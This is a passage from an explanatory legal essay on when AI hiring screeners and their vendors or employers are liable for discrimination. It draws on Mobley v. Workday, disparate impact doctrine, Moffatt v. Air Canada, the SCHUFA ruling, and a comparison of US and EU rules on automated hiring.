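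The two accounts can both be true. In the running case, the screener recommends A, and the recruiter decides what happens to B with a click. A vendor could truthfully say that its tool made no hiring decision, but B doesn't need to prove that it did, because an agent under Lin's test only has to take part in the process. Workday's point about control would be a stronger defence if the evidence showed that its tools only apply each employer's criteria, as the spreadsheet does. Lin has said Workday can argue this at the later stage.

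The vendor in the running case would struggle to argue that its tool is like a spreadsheet. The employer supplied the criteria, but a language model has to judge how good A's skills are and how much a gap in B's employment matters. A tool that only counted listed certificates would be closer to a spreadsheet. Lin's test may therefore give vendors a reason to leave more of the judgment to employers, or at least to state in their contracts that they do.

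The vendor's choice of words could also count against it. Mobley's lawyers used Workday's marketing to show that it makes recommendations. B's lawyers could likewise use the on-screen message "I believe A is the stronger candidate" as evidence that the vendor sells a product that evaluates people, without claiming that the screener has a mind. The message would help B to keep the vendor in the case, even though critics of mental verbs fear that such words help companies avoid blame.

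### Intent, impact and the machine's "motive"

Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination in 2024 but let his disparate impact claims proceed. Intentional discrimination, or *disparate treatment*, requires proof that the defendant treated someone worse because of a protected trait, such as race. Mobley argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but Lin ruled that knowing about them is not enough under the case law. She left him free to restore the claims if he finds evidence that Workday intended those effects.

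Intent in this sense doesn't require hostility. In 1991 the US Supreme Court ruled against Johnson Controls, a battery manufacturer that barred women who could become pregnant from jobs involving lead. The company said it was protecting unborn children, but the court held that the policy was intentional discrimination because it openly treated women differently. If an engineer at the vendor adds "prefer applicants under 40" to the prompt because they sincerely believe young teams work better, the vendor has the intent the law requires.

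*Disparate impact* concerns results. The doctrine goes back to Griggs v. Duke Power, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a company that required a high school diploma and test scores for jobs that people without them could do well. The requirements excluded far more Black applicants than White ones, and the court held them unlawful without finding that the company had meant to exclude anyone. A claimant today has to identify a practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. The employer can respond that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business, but the claimant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer as well with less disparity.

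Suppose the screener shortlists 30 of 200 women and 50 of 200 men. The selection rates are 15% and 25%:

impact ratio = 15% / 25% = 0.6

US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Courts also consider whether chance could explain the gap. If the screener were equally likely to shortlist men and women, the standard error of the difference between their shortlisting rates would be about 4 points, so a gap of 10 points is 2.5 standard errors, which would usually be enough to take seriously. The calculation doesn't depend on what the screener believed about women or what anybody wanted.

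B's single rejection would be weak evidence in such a claim. Lin contrasted Mobley with an earlier plaintiff who had asked a court to infer a disparity from his own dismissal alone. Mobley had more than 100 rejections, which Lin compared to 100 similar applicants being rejected by a single employer. B would therefore need the records of other applicants or a group to join.

The screener's "motive" is therefore irrelevant to an impact claim. In a treatment claim, courts look for the intent of a person or company, and the software's inner workings matter mainly as evidence. In experiments, Karvonen and Marks changed decisions by editing the models' internal representations of race. If a similar edit changes B's score, B has good evidence that race made a difference. It is still hard to say whether the employer or vendor treated B worse "because of" race if nobody there wanted or knew of it.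 Lin didn't have to decide this because Mobley had no such evidence.

A machine's lack of motive could weaken B's legal claim in one respect. In Staub v. Proctor Hospital (2011), supervisors hostile to a technician's service in the army reserve made reports that led an unbiased manager to dismiss him. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable because the supervisors had acted from that hostility and meant to get him dismissed. If a prejudiced consultant marked B down and the recruiter relied on it, B could try a similar argument. If a vendor trained a screener on that consultant's old ratings, the same prejudice could lower B's score, but B might find nobody involved in this hire who had meant any harm.

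B would then have only an impact claim, which is worth less because Title VII allows punitive damages and damages for distress only for intentional discrimination. A lawyer on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* notes that President Trump issued an executive order in 2025 against the use of disparate impact by the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still rely on disparate impact.

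Courts in other areas of law have also had to find a state of mind when only programs were acting. In Quoine v B2C2, the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades that two companies' software had made in April 2017. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange using a program that one of its directors had written. When a fault cut the exchange off from outside prices, the program used a price the director had set for such gaps, which was ten bitcoins for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's system bought at that price to close out customers' positions. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

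Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because B2C2 had known the buyers were making a mistake. No one at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened, so in 2020 a majority of the court looked at what the programmer had known, from when he wrote the program until it made the contracts. He had not expected anyone to trade at that price by mistake, so the defence failed. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

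The majority's approach works for a program that does only what its author wrote, and the trial judge had warned that artificial intelligence might need different treatment. The author of the screener's prompt knows that they told the model to weigh skills and experience. If the model also favours polished prose, the author may never find out, and a court that looked only at the programmer's knowledge would find that the programmer didn't know about this preference. Mance's approach would help B more, because any reasonable recruiter who saw a surgeon's score fall by 40 points when the surname changed would realise that something had gone wrong.

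### A chatbot that was supposed to answer for itself

Employers might argue more simply that the software acted by itself. Air Canada made nearly this argument in Moffatt v. Air Canada, a small claim decided by a tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. Another page of the airline's website ruled out refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

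The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so the tribunal ordered it to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

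A small-claims tribunal's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Moffatt had relied on what the chatbot wrote, whereas B never saw the sentence about A. But the tribunal's reasoning would apply easily to an employer that answered B's complaint with "our screener believed another candidate was stronger". Even if that were true, the screener would still be the employer's tool. The tribunal reached its decision without discussing whether the chatbot believed its answer about fares.

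Connecticut has a similar rule in statute. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the state's Senate Bill 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 1, 2026, and calls the provision the strictest of its kind in any US state. The provision may not change many results, because the Supreme Court wrote in 1978 that employers can't avoid their duties by handing a discriminatory program to someone else. Lin quoted that passage against Workday.

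### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. This rule seems easy to avoid, since one company can calculate a score and leave the decision to another.

The EU Court of Justice ruled on that arrangement in December 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, the agency explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

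The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to hold to account, because SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but said it had decided nothing, and the bank had made the decision but couldn't explain the score. Lin was applying a different kind of law when she discussed the vendor that secretly screens out graduates of Black colleges, but she also refused to let a division of labour leave the affected person in that position.

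The court in SCHUFA called a score a "decision" because of how banks used it. A score of 82 could therefore be a decision at one employer and merely information at another, even if the same model produced it from the same résumé. The experiments on reviewers suggest that employers' own policies would be poor evidence of how the score is used, since people can follow a recommendation closely while believing that they are in control.

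### Five tests for when an output counts

Legislators have drawn the line in different places:

| Law | When an output or system counts | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions | In force; enforced since July 2023 |
| California's employment regulations | The system makes a decision about a job or helps a person to make one | In force since October 1, 2025 |
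| Colorado, SB 26-189 | The output materially influences an important decision, such as hiring | Takes effect January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is solely automated and significant; under SCHUFA, this can include a score that someone else draws strongly on | In force |
| EU AI Act | The provider intends the system for recruitment, for example to filter applications or evaluate candidates | Main duties for hiring systems start December 2, 2027 |

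California's test is the easiest to meet, because a system only has to help with a decision. The screener would qualify even if the recruiter read every application. Ordinary discrimination law applies, along with a duty to keep the system's data for four years. The regulations also treat someone who screens applicants for an employer through an automated system as the employer's agent, which is close to Lin's reading of the federal statutes. A court may consider whether anyone tested the system for bias, so a vendor's failure to test may count against it.

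Colorado's 2024 statute would have required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it on May 14, 2026, before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops that duty. The new law mostly requires notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law in court, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that this could delay it. The phrase "materially influence" would probably cover a ranking that led a recruiter to skip B's application, but it is less clear whether it would cover one that the recruiter looked at only after choosing A.

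Unlike the others, the EU AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, so software for evaluating candidates is "high-risk" even if a particular recruiter ignores it. Its provider will have to manage risks, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for hiring systems.

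The vendor's wording has some legal effect under the AI Act, which defines a system's intended purpose partly by what the provider writes in its instructions and sales materials. A brochure promising that "Robin tells you who the stronger candidate is" would be evidence that Robin is a recruitment system, and so would one saying "Robin scores candidates against your criteria". The vendor gains nothing by replacing "believes" with "scores", because both words would describe the evaluation of candidates.

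### A and B in New York and Dublin

Suppose the job is in New York City and the employer rejects everyone who scores below 70. Local Law 144 covers the screener because the employer relies on its output alone to reject those applicants, even if the recruiter reads the other applications carefully. The employer must have had an independent bias audit within the past year, publish a summary of it, and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

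B gains little from this. The audit reports impact ratios for sex, race and ethnicity but not for age or disability. The city sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the screener, although anyone with a disparate impact claim could use that ratio as evidence. The law doesn't entitle B to an explanation of the 76 or a review by a person. Penalties go up to $1,500 per violation per day, but the city has rarely looked for violations. It had found one problem among 32 companies. When state auditors reviewed the same companies in December 2025, they identified at least 17 possible problems.

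If the job is in Dublin, the GDPR applies. As under the UK regulator's guidance, inviting A could count as a person's decision while rejecting B might not. B has a good argument that a rejection after only a glance was effectively automated, or that the recruiter drew so strongly on the score that the score was itself the decision. Article 22 allows such decisions only in limited circumstances, such as with the applicant's explicit consent. Even then, B would normally have the right to contest the result, give their side and have a person intervene.

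B could also ask how the screener reached its score. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to a comprehensible explanation of how a company used their data, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough. The court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be sufficient. B would learn more from "With two more years of experience, you would have scored 83" than the recruiter learns from "mainly for her skills."

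It is less certain who would have to give this explanation. SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business, but a screening vendor often handles applicants' data on the employer's instructions. In that case, B's request would go to the employer, which would need the vendor's help to answer it.

The two tests can also give different results on whether the screener counts at all. Suppose the employer drops the threshold and gives the recruiter a marking sheet and six minutes for each application. The screener's score makes up 50% of the total, experience 30% and a writing sample 20%. A's 82 is worth 41 points and B's 76 is worth 38. The recruiter gives A 36 of the remaining 50 points and B 40, so B wins by 78 to 77.

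New York's law still covers the screener because its score has more weight than any other criterion, even though the recruiter's marks reversed its ranking. In Dublin, A would struggle to show that her rejection was automated, because a person assessed her application and that assessment decided the outcome. If the employer cut the score's share to 30% and raised experience to 50%, New York's law would normally not cover the screener either. The employer would then not have to have the screener audited or notify applicants under that law, although a biased score could still lose someone the job in a close contest.
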